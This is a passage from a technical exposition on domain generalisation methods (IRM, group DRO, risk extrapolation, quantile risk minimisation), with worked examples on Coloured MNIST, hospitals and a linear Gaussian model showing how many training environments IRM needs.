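$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{E} R_{e_i}(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_{e_i}(\bar w\circ\Phi) \;\text{ for every } i$$

where w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. The constraint requires that nobody could improve the predictor in any training environment by replacing w and leaving Φ alone. If Φ kept the colour of the background, the best classifier would rely on it more in a country where 90% of cows stand on grass than in one where 80% do, so no single w would be optimal in both. The sum of risks is there because a Φ that discards everything can also satisfy the constraint.

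For squared error and the usual classification loss, the constraint means that the average label, given the features, is the same in every training environment. Invariant causal prediction tests a stronger condition, that the whole distribution of the label given the features stays the same. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the noise in Y differs between environments, so the stronger test rejects even the true cause, which IRM can still accept.

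The problem has two levels, since checking each constraint means solving another minimisation. Arjovsky and colleagues first considered measuring how far w was from the best classifier in each environment. But in their example, this distance jumps when Φ drops X₂ entirely, because the best classifier can scale X₂ back up even if Φ shrinks it almost to nothing.

Their practical version, *IRMv1*, avoids this by fixing the classifier at the number 1 and letting Φ do all the work:

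$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{E} \Big[ R_{e_i}(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\, R_{e_i}(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big]$$

The second term is the squared slope of the risk with respect to w at w = 1. If scaling all the predictions up or down a little would reduce the risk in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the penalty is positive. The user chooses the penalty's weight, λ, and at λ = 0 IRMv1 is pooled ERM.

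### Coloured MNIST

To test IRMv1, Arjovsky and colleagues built the coloured digits that Wang and colleagues later adapted. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a predictor using shape alone can reach at most 75% accuracy. Each digit is red or green, and the colour disagrees with the label in 10% of images in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

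| Predictor | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Pooled ERM learned to rely on colour and failed when the relationship between colour and label reversed. IRMv1 came fairly close to the performance of a model trained without colour, but its accuracy in the training environments was 16.6 percentage points lower than ERM's.

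This comparison gave IRMv1 an unfair advantage. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's training settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, but chose those of pooled ERM arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues tried many random settings for both methods, IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss. But anyone who picked the model with the best training objective, without looking at the test data, would have got one that did worse than always answering "don't know".

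### How many environments the original theorem asks for

Arjovsky and colleagues also proved when invariance across training environments extends to all environments. Their theorem concerns a linear model in which the inputs are a scrambled mixture of stable and unstable variables. Let d be the number of inputs and r the rank of the representation, roughly the number of independent features it keeps. The theorem requires

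$$E > d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments, and they must be in *linear general position*, which rules out environments that merely repeat one another's information. Each environment in such a position removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions.

The condition is easier to meet when the representation keeps more features. With ten inputs, a representation of rank 1 needs 20 environments, one of rank 5 needs eight and one of rank 10 needs two. Kamath and colleagues describe Coloured MNIST images as having 14 × 14 pixels in two colour channels, which makes 392 inputs. With that many inputs, a linear representation of rank 10 would need 422 environments, but the experiment had two.

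The theorem doesn't apply to that experiment, because a neural network is not linear. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to state a similar condition for non-linear representations but found none that they could prove held in nearly all cases. They suspected that two environments are often enough in practice, because only the causal features could then make the average labels match across both. Rosenfeld and colleagues later gave a simpler threshold, E > d_e, and showed that IRM can fail badly with non-linear predictors.

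Arjovsky and colleagues left another question open: could a predictor that isn't invariant slip past both the penalty and the risk term in IRMv1?

### When the penalty misses its target

Kamath and colleagues showed that it could, using a version of Coloured MNIST reduced to two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The "digit" X₁ is Y flipped with probability 0.1, and the "colour" X₂ is Y flipped with probability β. The training environments have β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, so the digit predicts Y better than the colour in both. The test environment has β = 0.9.

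They compared pooled ERM, exact IRM and *linear IRM*, the version that IRMv1 approaches as λ grows, all with unlimited data. Each predictor outputs a number whose sign gives the predicted label and whose size reflects confidence. The loss is half the squared difference between this number and Y.

| Method | Confidence if digit and colour agree | Confidence if they disagree | Training losses | Test loss |
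|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM relies on the colour more than pooled ERM does, and its test loss is higher.

Exact IRM requires that the average label be correct for each value of the output. Among the images to which a predictor gives 0.29, for instance, the average label must be 0.29 in every environment. Linear IRM checks only one equation per environment:

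$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[(\Phi(X)-Y)\,\Phi(X)\big] = 0$$

Two errors can cancel in this equation. In both training environments, the prediction of 0.96 when digit and colour agree is slightly overconfident, and the prediction of 0.29 when they disagree is underconfident. The two errors' contributions sum to exactly zero.

Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't solve this, because both sides of the equation are linear in β, so a predictor that satisfies it at two values of β satisfies it at all of them. Among these solutions, linear IRM selects the one with the lowest average training loss, which is the invariant predictor only if the average β is between about 0.29 and 0.71.

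All three predictors follow the digit in this example, so they make the same number of errors and differ only in confidence. The failure is therefore milder than pooled ERM's 17.1% accuracy on Coloured MNIST. Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits with these flip rates. IRMv1 lost its advantage over pooled ERM but did about as well.

They found other problems that affect exact IRM too. In one family of environments, two features are each invariant, but the loss from using the second varies between environments. If the second does better in all the training environments, IRM selects it, even though the first has the lower maximum loss across the family. The field's stricter definition of invariant features, which requires the joint distribution of features and label to stay fixed, would avoid this mistake. But no useful feature can meet that requirement if, say,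 a disease is more common at some hospitals than at others.

Sampling noise can also make linear IRM fail. Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which linear IRM learns the right predictor, and changed the flip rates slightly to imitate finite samples. The digit's flip rate, for example, went from 0.25 in all three to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251. No useful predictor was then exactly invariant, and linear IRM returned zero for every input. IRMv1 can tolerate some noise if λ is not too large, but there was no principled way to choose λ.

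### When IRM and pooled ERM part ways

Ahuja and colleagues asked which kinds of shift give IRM an advantage. In two situations, they compared pooled ERM with a version of IRM that allows a small violation, ε, of the invariance condition.

Under covariate shift, both methods converge on the true labelling rule if the class of predictors contains it and every environment covers all possible inputs. They also need similar numbers of examples, so neither has a clear advantage.

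Pooled ERM and IRM differ when an input is an effect of the label, as coughing is of cancer, or when a hidden variable influences both the input and the label. In these cases, pooled ERM keeps using the unstable input even with unlimited data, while IRM gets within a distance of order √ε of the best invariant predictor using on the order of 1/ε² examples. The IRM result holds for linear and polynomial models whose environments are diverse enough. For a polynomial of degree p with n inputs, the number of environments has to grow like nᵖ. Ahuja and colleagues later corrected an error in the proof for the linear case, which did not change their main findings.

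Experiments on four versions of Coloured MNIST compared IRM with pooled ERM. In each version, the colour cue was reversed between the training and test environments. In the first, the correlation between colour and label came only from how the images were selected, which is a covariate shift, and the two methods performed similarly. In the others, the colour depended on the label, on a hidden variable or on a mixture of the two, and IRM did better. With the hidden variable, however, IRM still had an error rate of 45%, compared with 70% for pooled ERM and 50% for random guessing.

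By this classification, the cow on the beach may not call for IRM. If people label photographs by looking at them, the label depends only on the image, and the background misleads because of which photographs were collected. Pooled ERM could then learn to ignore the background if the training data included enough cows on sand. A chest radiograph labelled by a separate laboratory test is different, because the disease causes what appears in the image, and the relation between image and label can change between hospitals.

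## Limited adversaries and guarantees for most environments

Guarding against an unlimited adversary can lead to large training errors, like those of the invariant rule in the example with X₁ and X₂. Minimising average risk allows smaller training errors, but the resulting predictor can fail completely at some hospitals. Several groups of researchers have looked for a compromise. Most restrict which environments the adversary can pick. Eastwood and colleagues drop the adversary and require a low risk in a chosen share of environments, such as 90%.

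### Mixtures of the training environments

Suppose one training hospital treats only children and another treats only elderly people. A new hospital treats both, and its patients resemble those in the training data. Its distribution is then a *mixture* of the two training distributions, and only the proportions are new. A mixture of E training environments has the form

$$P_q = \sum_{i=1}^{E} q_i P_{e_i}$$

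where the weights q₁, …, q_E are at least zero and sum to 1. *Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the highest risk over all such mixtures. The adversary can choose any proportions, but it can't add a new kind of patient or change how symptoms relate to disease within a training environment.

There are infinitely many mixtures, so this looks harder than min-max ERM, which considers only the E training environments. In their 2021 paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the two problems are equivalent (their Proposition 1). The proof takes two lines:

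$$R_q(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{E} q_i R_{e_i}(f)$$

$$\phantom{R_q(f)} \le \max_{i} R_{e_i}(f)$$

The equality holds because risk is an average over examples, and the inequality holds because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. The adversary reaches this maximum by putting all the weight on the training environment with the highest risk.

A predictor with an error of 8% at the children's hospital and 12% at the other hospital has an error between 8% and 12% at every hospital whose patient distribution is a mixture of the two. This guarantee requires only two training environments and no meta-distribution.

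Group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the training environments. In Coloured MNIST, colour disagrees with the label in 10% to 20% of images in every such mixture, but in 90% of images in the test environment. Eastwood and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 27.3% for group DRO, about the same as the 27.9% for pooled ERM and much worse than guessing.

The set of mixtures also depends on how the data were divided into environments, and the data don't show which division is right. For example, the adversary can vary the proportions of a hospital's children's ward and geriatric ward if the hospital records them as separate environments, but not if it supplies one combined dataset.

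### When the noisiest environment decides

In *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026) study the same objective, which they call *maximum risk minimisation*, for predicting numbers instead of categories. They show that with squared error, a single noisy environment can determine the answer.

In an invented example, a learner must predict one constant, c, for every patient at two hospitals. The labels have mean 0 and variance 1 at hospital 1, and mean 2 and variance 9 at hospital 2. The mean squared errors are then 1 + c² and 9 + (c − 2)². *Excess error* is the error at a hospital minus the lowest error that any predictor in the class could have there.

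| Prediction c | Error at hospital 1 | Error at hospital 2 | Highest error | Highest excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

Maximum risk minimisation chooses c = 2, the best prediction for hospital 2. No prediction has an error below 9 there, so reducing the error at hospital 1 cannot lower the maximum risk.

In the general result of Freni and colleagues, the noisiest environment alone determines the learned predictor if its noise variance is at least as large as every other environment's noise variance plus the mean squared difference between the two environments' best predictions. The condition holds here because 9 is more than 1 + 4. If the noise variance at hospital 2 were 3, the condition would fail, and the result would be c = 1.5, a compromise between the two hospitals.

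Their remedy is to minimise the highest excess error, which gives c = 1. They call excess error "regret", a word with a different meaning in online learning. The noise cancels out, so the answer is the same as with noiseless labels. They also prove that the mixture result still holds. Even the best single predictor for a mixture can't do better than a separate best predictor for each part, so a mixture's excess error is at most the weighted average of the excess errors in the training environments.

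If the inputs have the same distribution in every environment, the guarantee for excess error also covers any environment, however noisy, in which the average label for each input is a weighted average of the training environments' averages. The guarantee for squared error can fail in such an environment, because it may be noisier than all the training environments.

*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for compressing data from several environments into a few dimensions. When noise levels differed, minimising the highest excess error approximately recovered the noiseless solution. Directly minimising the highest reconstruction error gave a higher worst-case reconstruction error.

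However, excess error is not always the right quantity to minimise. If large errors harm patients whatever their cause, c = 2 may be the better choice because its highest error is 9 instead of 10. Whether the user should care about excess error or total error can't be determined from the data.

Freni and colleagues adapted random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to minimise the highest squared error. They grew the trees as usual and then recalculated the value each tree predicts in each of its final regions. In a simulation with three equally noisy environments, this reduced the highest error from 24.9 to 16.8, close to the best possible value of 16.6. The average error rose only from 12.8 to 13.7.

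They also predicted house values in the 25 largest counties of California, divided into five geographical groups. For each group, they trained on the other 20 counties and recorded the highest error among the five left out. Their method did best in four of the five groups, and its improvement over ordinary random forests was statistically significant in three. It also had a lower maximum error than ordinary random forests in 126 of 200 random sets of five test counties. The mixture theorem doesn't guarantee this, because a new county need not be a mixture of the training counties.

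### Weights below zero

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) assumes that differences between the training environments show what kinds of change to expect, but that future changes may be larger. It therefore allows the weights in a mixture to be slightly negative, as low as −b for a user-chosen b, as long as they still sum to 1. When b = 0, the method is group DRO.

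To maximise the risk, the adversary gives the lowest permitted weight, −b, to every environment except the worst one. The worst one then gets 1 + (E − 1)b. This gives the formula in Proposition 2 of Rosenfeld and colleagues:

$$\max_{q_i \ge -b,\; \sum q_i = 1} \; \sum_{i=1}^{E} q_i R_{e_i}(f) \;=\; (1+Eb)\max_i R_{e_i}(f) \;-\; b\sum_{i=1}^{E} R_{e_i}(f)$$

So the adversary again has only E choices that matter, one for each training environment.

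In Coloured MNIST with two environments, for example, a predictor that uses only colour errs on 10% of images in the first environment and 20% in the second, while one that uses only shape errs on 25% in both. The worst permitted weights for the colour predictor are −b on the first environment and 1 + b on the second, which give a risk of 20% + b × 10%. The shape predictor's risk is 25% under any permitted weights.

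| Limit b | Highest risk, colour | Highest risk, shape | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 25% | Colour |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | Tie |
| 1 | 30% | 25% | Shape |
| 7 | 90% | 25% | Shape |

At b = 7, the adversary can produce the actual test environment, in which colour is wrong 90% of the time.

Once b exceeds 0.5, the learner chooses the shape predictor even though it does worse than colour in both training environments. Group DRO could never choose shape here, because colour has the lower risk in every mixture of the environments. Min-max ERM kept relying on X₂ for the same reason. With two environments, the formula above equals the average risk plus (½ + b) times the difference between the two risks. Larger values of b therefore penalise unequal risks more heavily, and the learner may accept a higher risk in its best environment to make the risks more equal.

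Krueger and colleagues found a related version, *V-REx*, easier to train. It adds a multiple of the variance of the training risks to their sum. On Coloured MNIST, with the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned partly on the test environment, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy, slightly more than IRM. It outperformed IRM on three variants in which the frequencies of the digits or shades changed as well. On four DomainBed datasets, however, its accuracy was within one percentage point of pooled ERM's.

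They also proved that equal risks can be enough to identify causes. Their theorem concerns a linear model with normally distributed noise. The training environments include three interventions on each input (30 for ten inputs), each fixing that input at a different value. If a predictor has the wrong coefficients, its risk under an intervention equals its risk without the intervention only when the fixed value solves a quadratic equation. That equation has at most two solutions, so at least one of the three interventions changes the predictor's risk.

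Equalising risks is a mistake when some environments are harder than others for every predictor. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the label is noisier in one environment, so the invariant rule has unequal errors, while pooled ERM's errors are lower and nearly equal. Risk extrapolation therefore ranks pooled ERM above the invariant rule, which is the causal one, at every value of b. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method performs poorly on such tasks, where IRM has an advantage.

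Negative weights can also describe environments that couldn't exist. With b = 7, the adversary may put a weight of 8 on the first environment and −7 on the second, which would make colour wrong in −60% of images. This is harmless here because it would lower the colour predictor's risk, but in general the learner may be guarding against impossible environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that extrapolation should be fundamentally harder than interpolation, whereas both games reduce to a choice from a finite list. This was one reason they replaced the single test with a repeated game.

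Choosing b is also a problem, because someone has to decide how much more future environments may differ than the observed ones do. In the table, b = 0.4 and b = 0.6 lead to opposite predictors, and the two training environments contain no information about which is right.

### Low risk in most likely environments

Eastwood and colleagues return to the assumption that environments come from a meta-distribution Q. Their *quantile risk minimisation* looks for the predictor with the lowest risk level t that holds in at least a share α of environments:

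$$\min_{f,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{e\sim Q}\big[R_e(f) \le t\big] \ge \alpha$$

This α is unrelated to the margin α of Dwork and colleagues. At α = 50%, the objective is the median risk, which describes a typical environment. At α = 100%, it is the maximum risk, except that it ignores environments with zero probability under Q. In finance, the same quantity applied to investment losses is called "value at risk".

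In the cow example with 5% of environments reversed, the background-based predictor B is better than the shape-based predictor A for any α up to 95%, and A is better above that. The user can therefore choose α according to how rare a failure must be before it can be ignored.

In practice, the learner has only a few training risks from which to estimate the upper tail. Treating these as the whole distribution would rule out any future risk above the highest one observed. Eastwood and colleagues avoid this with *kernel density estimation*, which draws a small bell curve around each training risk and adds the curves together. The combined curve extends beyond the highest training risk, and they estimate the quantile from it.

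A simpler version fits one normal distribution to the training risks. The estimated quantile is then the mean risk plus about 1.3 standard deviations at α = 90%, or 2.3 at α = 99%. In Coloured MNIST, the colour predictor's training risks of 10% and 20% have a mean of 15% and a sample standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Its estimated quantile exceeds the shape predictor's 25% once α is above about 92%. As α approaches 100%, the standard deviation dominates and pushes the learner towards equal risks, much as in V-REx. Eastwood and colleagues prove that in some linear models this leads to the causal predictor, provided that its risk is the same in every environment, so uneven noise can make this method fail too.

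With kernel density estimation and a network first trained by pooled ERM, their method reached 71.4% test accuracy on Coloured MNIST. V-REx reached 71.6%, IRM reached 69.7%, and a model trained on greyscale images reached 72.1%. Without the initial ERM training, their method reached 53.4%.

A more informative test used iWildCam, which contains wildlife photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. The table gives the average loss per photograph, summarised across the test cameras.

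| Method | Mean | 90% quantile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile risk, α = 90% | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile risk, α = 99% | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Quantile risk minimisation did better in the tail. As expected, raising α from 90% to 99% lowered the highest loss but raised the loss at the 90% quantile. Group DRO had a higher maximum loss than pooled ERM, even though it minimises the maximum over the training cameras. Surprisingly, quantile risk minimisation also had a lower mean loss than pooled ERM. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or harder than the training cameras.

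They also tried a dataset of molecules with 44,930 training environments. Pooled ERM had the lowest mean loss, at 0.051, but its highest loss was 16.04. With α = 99%, the mean was 0.053 and the highest was 7.16. The environments contained 3.6 molecules each on average, so the highest loss depends on very few examples.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the numbers of environments and examples grow. They concede that this takes many environments. With only a few, they say, α still controls how cautious the learner is but can't be interpreted precisely as a probability. Smoothing also can't account for a failure that never appears in the data. For example, if no training environment is reversed, the normal version estimates a standard deviation of zero for predictor B and predicts a risk of 2% everywhere.

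They object that other methods assume only certain kinds of shift can occur. They consider this assumption hard to justify, and impossible to test when nobody knows the mechanism behind the shifts. They argue that people can, however, arrange to sample environments at random. They propose selecting 100 US hospitals at random, labelling data from each, training with the desired α and deploying the predictor at all US hospitals. They admit that this would be expensive and vulnerable to new hospitals.

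Even with this plan, only some values of α are meaningful. A random sample of 100 hospitals has about a 37% chance of containing none of the worst 1%, so the sample provides little information about α = 99%. The user can choose α according to how much failure is tolerable, but needs enough environments to support that choice. Environments outside the α fraction are also as unprotected as they are under the guarantee of Dwork and colleagues.

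### Shifts in directions that nobody has seen

Krueger and colleagues extrapolate along the differences between the training environments. A new environment may also differ in some entirely new way. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask what a learner can still achieve then. They work with a linear model:

$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = \theta\cdot X_e + \xi$$

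Here A_e is a shift specific to environment e, and θ contains the effects of the inputs on the label. The noise terms η and ξ have the same joint distribution in every environment, but hidden variables may make them correlated. One training environment has no shift and serves as a reference.

If a training environment shifts an input, the change in the label reveals that input's effect. If no training environment shifts the input, its correlation with the label may come from its effect, a hidden variable or both. The training environments therefore determine θ only in the directions in which they differ.

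The *robust risk* is the highest risk over all test shifts up to a given strength. The learner can calculate it, even without knowing all of θ, if the test shifts are only in directions seen in training. *Anchor regression* relies on this. If the shifts include unseen directions, many values of θ fit the training data equally well but give different robust risks. The robust risk is then only *partially identified*, and Kostin and colleagues minimise the highest of its possible values. Their adversary chooses both the shift, up to a limited strength, and the unknown effects, up to a limited size.

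A one-input example shows what follows. No training environment shifts the input. In the reference environment, it has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the label, and its true effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Let k be the coefficient that the predictor gives to the input, and let u be the largest permitted mean square of the test shift. The highest possible error is

$$R_0(k) + u\,(1+|k|)^2$$

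where R₀(k) is the error in the reference environment. The second term is the harm from the shift when the true effect has size 1 and the opposite sign to k.

With no shift, the best coefficient is 0.5, as in ordinary regression. At u = 0.25 it is 0.2, and from u = 0.5 onwards it is zero. Kostin and colleagues prove more generally that once shifts in unseen directions are strong enough, the best predictor does not use those directions at all. Its error still rises, because the label moves with the shift. In the example, the increase is u, while the error of a predictor that keeps k = 0.5 could rise by 2.25u.

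They tested this on data on gene activity in single cells, predicting each of 28 selected genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each training set combined ordinary cells with cells in which researchers had suppressed one of the three input genes. The test sets contained cells with the same input suppressed, cells with a different input suppressed, or a mixture, so the share of unseen shifts ranged from 0% to 100%.

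When the test data contained no unseen shifts, anchor regression and a related method did best. When they contained some, both did worse than pooled least squares (pooled ERM for linear prediction). The method of Kostin and colleagues then did better than all of them, and its lead grew with the share of unseen shifts. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger. The result is more convincing than a simulation because the data are real and need not follow the linear model, but all 28 tasks come from one dataset.

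The method needs limits on the strength of unseen shifts and on the size of the unknown effects. Unlabelled inputs from the new environment can supply the limit on strength, but in domain generalisation the learner has no such inputs during training. The limit on effects must come from outside knowledge, because the training environments never shifted the inputs in question. In the one-input example, a user who believed the true effect was between −0.1 and 0.1 would keep relying on the input until u reached 5, ten times the earlier threshold.

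## How many environments single out the invariant features in a linear model

Kostin and colleagues needed outside knowledge because their training environments never shifted some of the inputs. IRM also depends on variety among the training environments. It can rule out an environmental feature only if the environments differ so much that no single classifier using that feature suits them all. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that, in a linear model simple enough to solve exactly, IRM needs more training environments than there are environmental features.

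### The Gaussian model

The label Y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. It comes with d_c invariant features, z_c, and d_e environmental features, z_e:

$$z_c \sim N(Y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(Y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

Each feature is a mean that changes sign with the label, plus independent noise. The identity matrix I gives every feature in a group the same noise variance. In the cow example, z_c would be measurements of the animal's shape and z_e measurements of the background.

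The values of η, μ_c and σ_c are the same in every environment. The environmental mean μ_e and variance σ_e² can take any values in a new environment, so the correlation between the environmental features and the label can vanish or reverse.

The learner observes only x = f(z_c, z_e), where f mixes the two groups of features without losing information. In this section f is linear, so a linear representation can separate the groups, but the learner has to find which combinations of inputs are invariant.

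If a feature has mean ±μ and variance σ², raising it by one unit adds 2μ/σ² to the log-odds that Y is +1, so the best classifier gives it the coefficient 2μ/σ². The optimal invariant predictor uses only the invariant features, with coefficients 2μ_c/σ_c² and an intercept of log(η/(1 − η)). When the two labels are equally common, its error rate is F(−‖μ_c‖/σ_c) in every environment, where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

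### The theorem

Call a representation *feasible* if it meets IRM's constraint, meaning that one classifier on top of it is optimal in every training environment. Theorem 5.1 has two parts:

- If E > d_e and the environments are not degenerate, every feasible linear representation uses only invariant features, unless its shared classifier is zero and so ignores the input.
- If E ≤ d_e and the environmental means are linearly independent, there is a feasible linear representation that uses environmental features and has a lower risk in every training environment than the optimal invariant predictor.

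The second part holds for both the error rate and the logistic loss. No predictor restricted to invariant features can beat the optimal invariant predictor, so the predictor that minimises the IRM objective must use environmental features. Better optimisation won't help, because the wrong predictor minimises the objective.

### Why a bad solution passes the test

The proof looks for a direction p in the space of environmental features along which signal and noise grow in proportion. If p has length 1, the combined feature p·z_e has mean ±p·μ_e and variance σ_e². Its best coefficient in environment e is therefore 2(p·μ_e)/σ_e². This is the same everywhere if

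$$p\cdot\mu_e = \sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

for some constant μ̃, and the shared coefficient is then 2μ̃. The feature's distribution still changes between environments, but IRM only checks whether the best classifier changes.

Each environment adds one linear equation for p, which has d_e components. A solution exists if there are no more equations than components and the means are linearly independent.

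An invented example has two environmental features, two training environments and equally common labels. The environmental means are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with variances 1 and 2. There is one invariant feature, with mean 0.5 and variance 1. The equations are then p₁ = μ̃ and p₂ = 2μ̃, which give

$$p = \frac{(1,\,2)}{\sqrt5}, \qquad \tilde\mu = \frac{1}{\sqrt5} \approx 0.447$$

The shared coefficient on p·z_e is about 0.894. The mean and variance of p·z_e are both twice as large in the second environment as in the first, so the best coefficient doesn't change.

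The invariant feature gets its usual coefficient, 2 × 0.5/1 = 1. The full predictor computes the score z_c + 0.4 z₁ + 0.8 z₂ and predicts +1 if the score is positive. In the first environment, the score has a mean of ±0.9 and a variance of 1.8, so the error rate is F(−0.9/√1.8), or about 25%.

| Environment | Environmental mean | Variance | Error, invariant predictor | Error, predictor using p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
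| Training 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 31% | 25% |
| Training 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 31% | 21% |
| Test | (−1, −1) | 1 | 31% | 70% |

The predictor using p satisfies IRM's constraint exactly and does better in both training environments. When the environmental correlations reverse, it does much worse than guessing.

With fewer environments than environmental features, IRM is even less constrained. A feasible representation can keep d_e − E directions perpendicular to all the observed means, in addition to p. The optimal classifier gives these directions a coefficient of zero, so only p affects the predictions.

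Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the same construction to V-REx, which penalises differences between the training risks. If all environments have the same variance, the predictor using p has the same risk in each of them, so its penalty is zero. This predictor therefore has a lower V-REx objective than the optimal invariant predictor, whatever the weight of the penalty.

### A third environment

Now add a training environment with mean (1, 1) and variance 1. Along the old direction p, its mean is 3/√5, or about 1.34, so the best coefficient there is about 2.68, three times the shared one. No other direction works either. The three equations are

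$$p_1 = \tilde\mu, \qquad p_2 = 2\tilde\mu, \qquad p_1 + p_2 = \tilde\mu$$

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives 3μ̃ = μ̃, so μ̃ = 0 and p = 0. With these means and variances, the constraint also rules out representations that combine z_c and the environmental features into a single number, leaving the invariant predictor as the only useful solution.

*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulations with two features. With two environments, two sets of features were both invariant, and the method divided its probability between them. Adding a third environment left only one invariant set.

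However, d_e + 1 environments are not always enough. The proof requires a certain ratio, calculated from the means and variances, to differ between at least two environments. With exactly d_e + 1 environments, the means satisfy only one linear relation, so the ratio is the same in all of them. The proof therefore doesn't cover this case, and blends can remain.

For instance, with the invariant feature as before, a single environmental feature could have mean 2 and variance 5 in one environment and mean 1 and variance 1 in a second. The blend 3z_c + z_e then has mean ±3.5 and variance 14 in the first environment, and mean ±2.5 and variance 10 in the second. Its best coefficient is 0.5 in both, so it is feasible even though E = 2 is greater than d_e = 1. Its error rates are about 17% and 21%, against 31% for the invariant predictor.

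A further environment removes this blend unless its mean and variance fit the same ratio. In general, d_e + 2 environments with unrelated parameters are enough for the proof. The correction is small when d_e is large, and it doesn't affect the second part of the theorem, that IRM fails with d_e or fewer environments.

### Doing without the invariant features

In the example with p, the bad predictor still used the invariant feature and merely added to it. One might hope that IRM would at least stay close to the invariant predictor. Theorem 5.3 shows that it need not. If E ≤ d_e and the means are independent, a feasible predictor that uses p·z_e alone has a lower error rate than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

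$$\sigma_e\tilde\mu > \frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2\,\sigma_e\tilde\mu\,\frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c} \ge \left|\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right|$$

The first condition compares the signal-to-noise ratio of p·z_e, on the left, with that of the invariant features, on the right. The second requires that neither label be too rare for the features to matter. It always holds when the labels are equally common.

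In the worked example, the invariant feature's ratio is 0.5. The ratio for p·z_e is 0.447 in the first environment and 0.632 in the second, so only the second meets the condition. Using p·z_e alone gives error rates of about 33% and 26%. Their average is below the invariant feature's 31%, so a learner limited to one of the two features and choosing by average training error would pick p·z_e. Using both features lowers the training errors further. In the test environment, the resulting predictor would be wrong about 91% of the time.

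How often the first condition holds depends on μ̃, which is 1 divided by the length of q, the shortest vector that satisfies q·μ_e = σ_e² for every environment e. In the example, q is (1, 2). Each additional environment adds an equation, which can make q longer but never shorter, so μ̃ falls or stays the same.

Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated how fast the signal-to-noise ratio of the purely environmental predictor p·z_e falls as the number of training environments, E, grows. With an environmental variance of 1, the ratio stayed close to √(d_e − E), where d_e is the number of environmental features. The ratio for typical invariant features would be about √d_c, where d_c is the number of invariant features. With 100 environmental and 10 invariant features, the environmental predictor would therefore have the higher ratio until training included about 90 environments.

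That figure depends on how the environments were generated. The environmental means varied widely around a common centre, so part of the environmental features' correlation with the label persisted across environments. If the correlations had nothing in common, the purely environmental predictor would lose its advantage with fewer environments.

### Comparison with the earlier condition

The theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues requires E > d − r + d/r, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation. Suppose there are three invariant and six environmental features, and the learner observes nine inputs. A representation that keeps exactly the invariant features has rank 3, so the theorem requires ten environments. The threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues is seven, or eight with the correction above.

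The difference is much larger when the same nine features are spread over many inputs, such as pixels. With 1,000 inputs and rank 3, the earlier condition requires 1,331 environments. The newer threshold doesn't change, because it depends on the number of features, not the number of inputs.

The two theorems also address different problems. Arjovsky and colleagues start from a representation of a given rank that is invariant across the training environments, and ask when it is invariant across all environments. They don't prove that minimising the IRM objective produces a representation of that rank, or show what happens with fewer environments than the theorem requires. Rosenfeld and colleagues characterise the minimum of the objective, but only for classification with Gaussian features. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem covers regression, doesn't require Gaussian variables and allows any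 correlation between the stable and unstable variables.

Arjovsky and colleagues call their condition pessimistic because the number of environments it requires grows with the number of parameters in the representation. Two environments were often enough in their experiments, and the newer threshold may explain why. Coloured MNIST has a single environmental feature, colour, so two environments exceed d_e, although the linear theory doesn't strictly apply there.

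The DomainBed datasets have three to six environments each, so they could have more environments than environmental features only if they had five such features or fewer. Natural photographs probably have far more. In a talk on their paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues said that having more environments than environmental features "seems unachievable in practice".

### Finding the minimum

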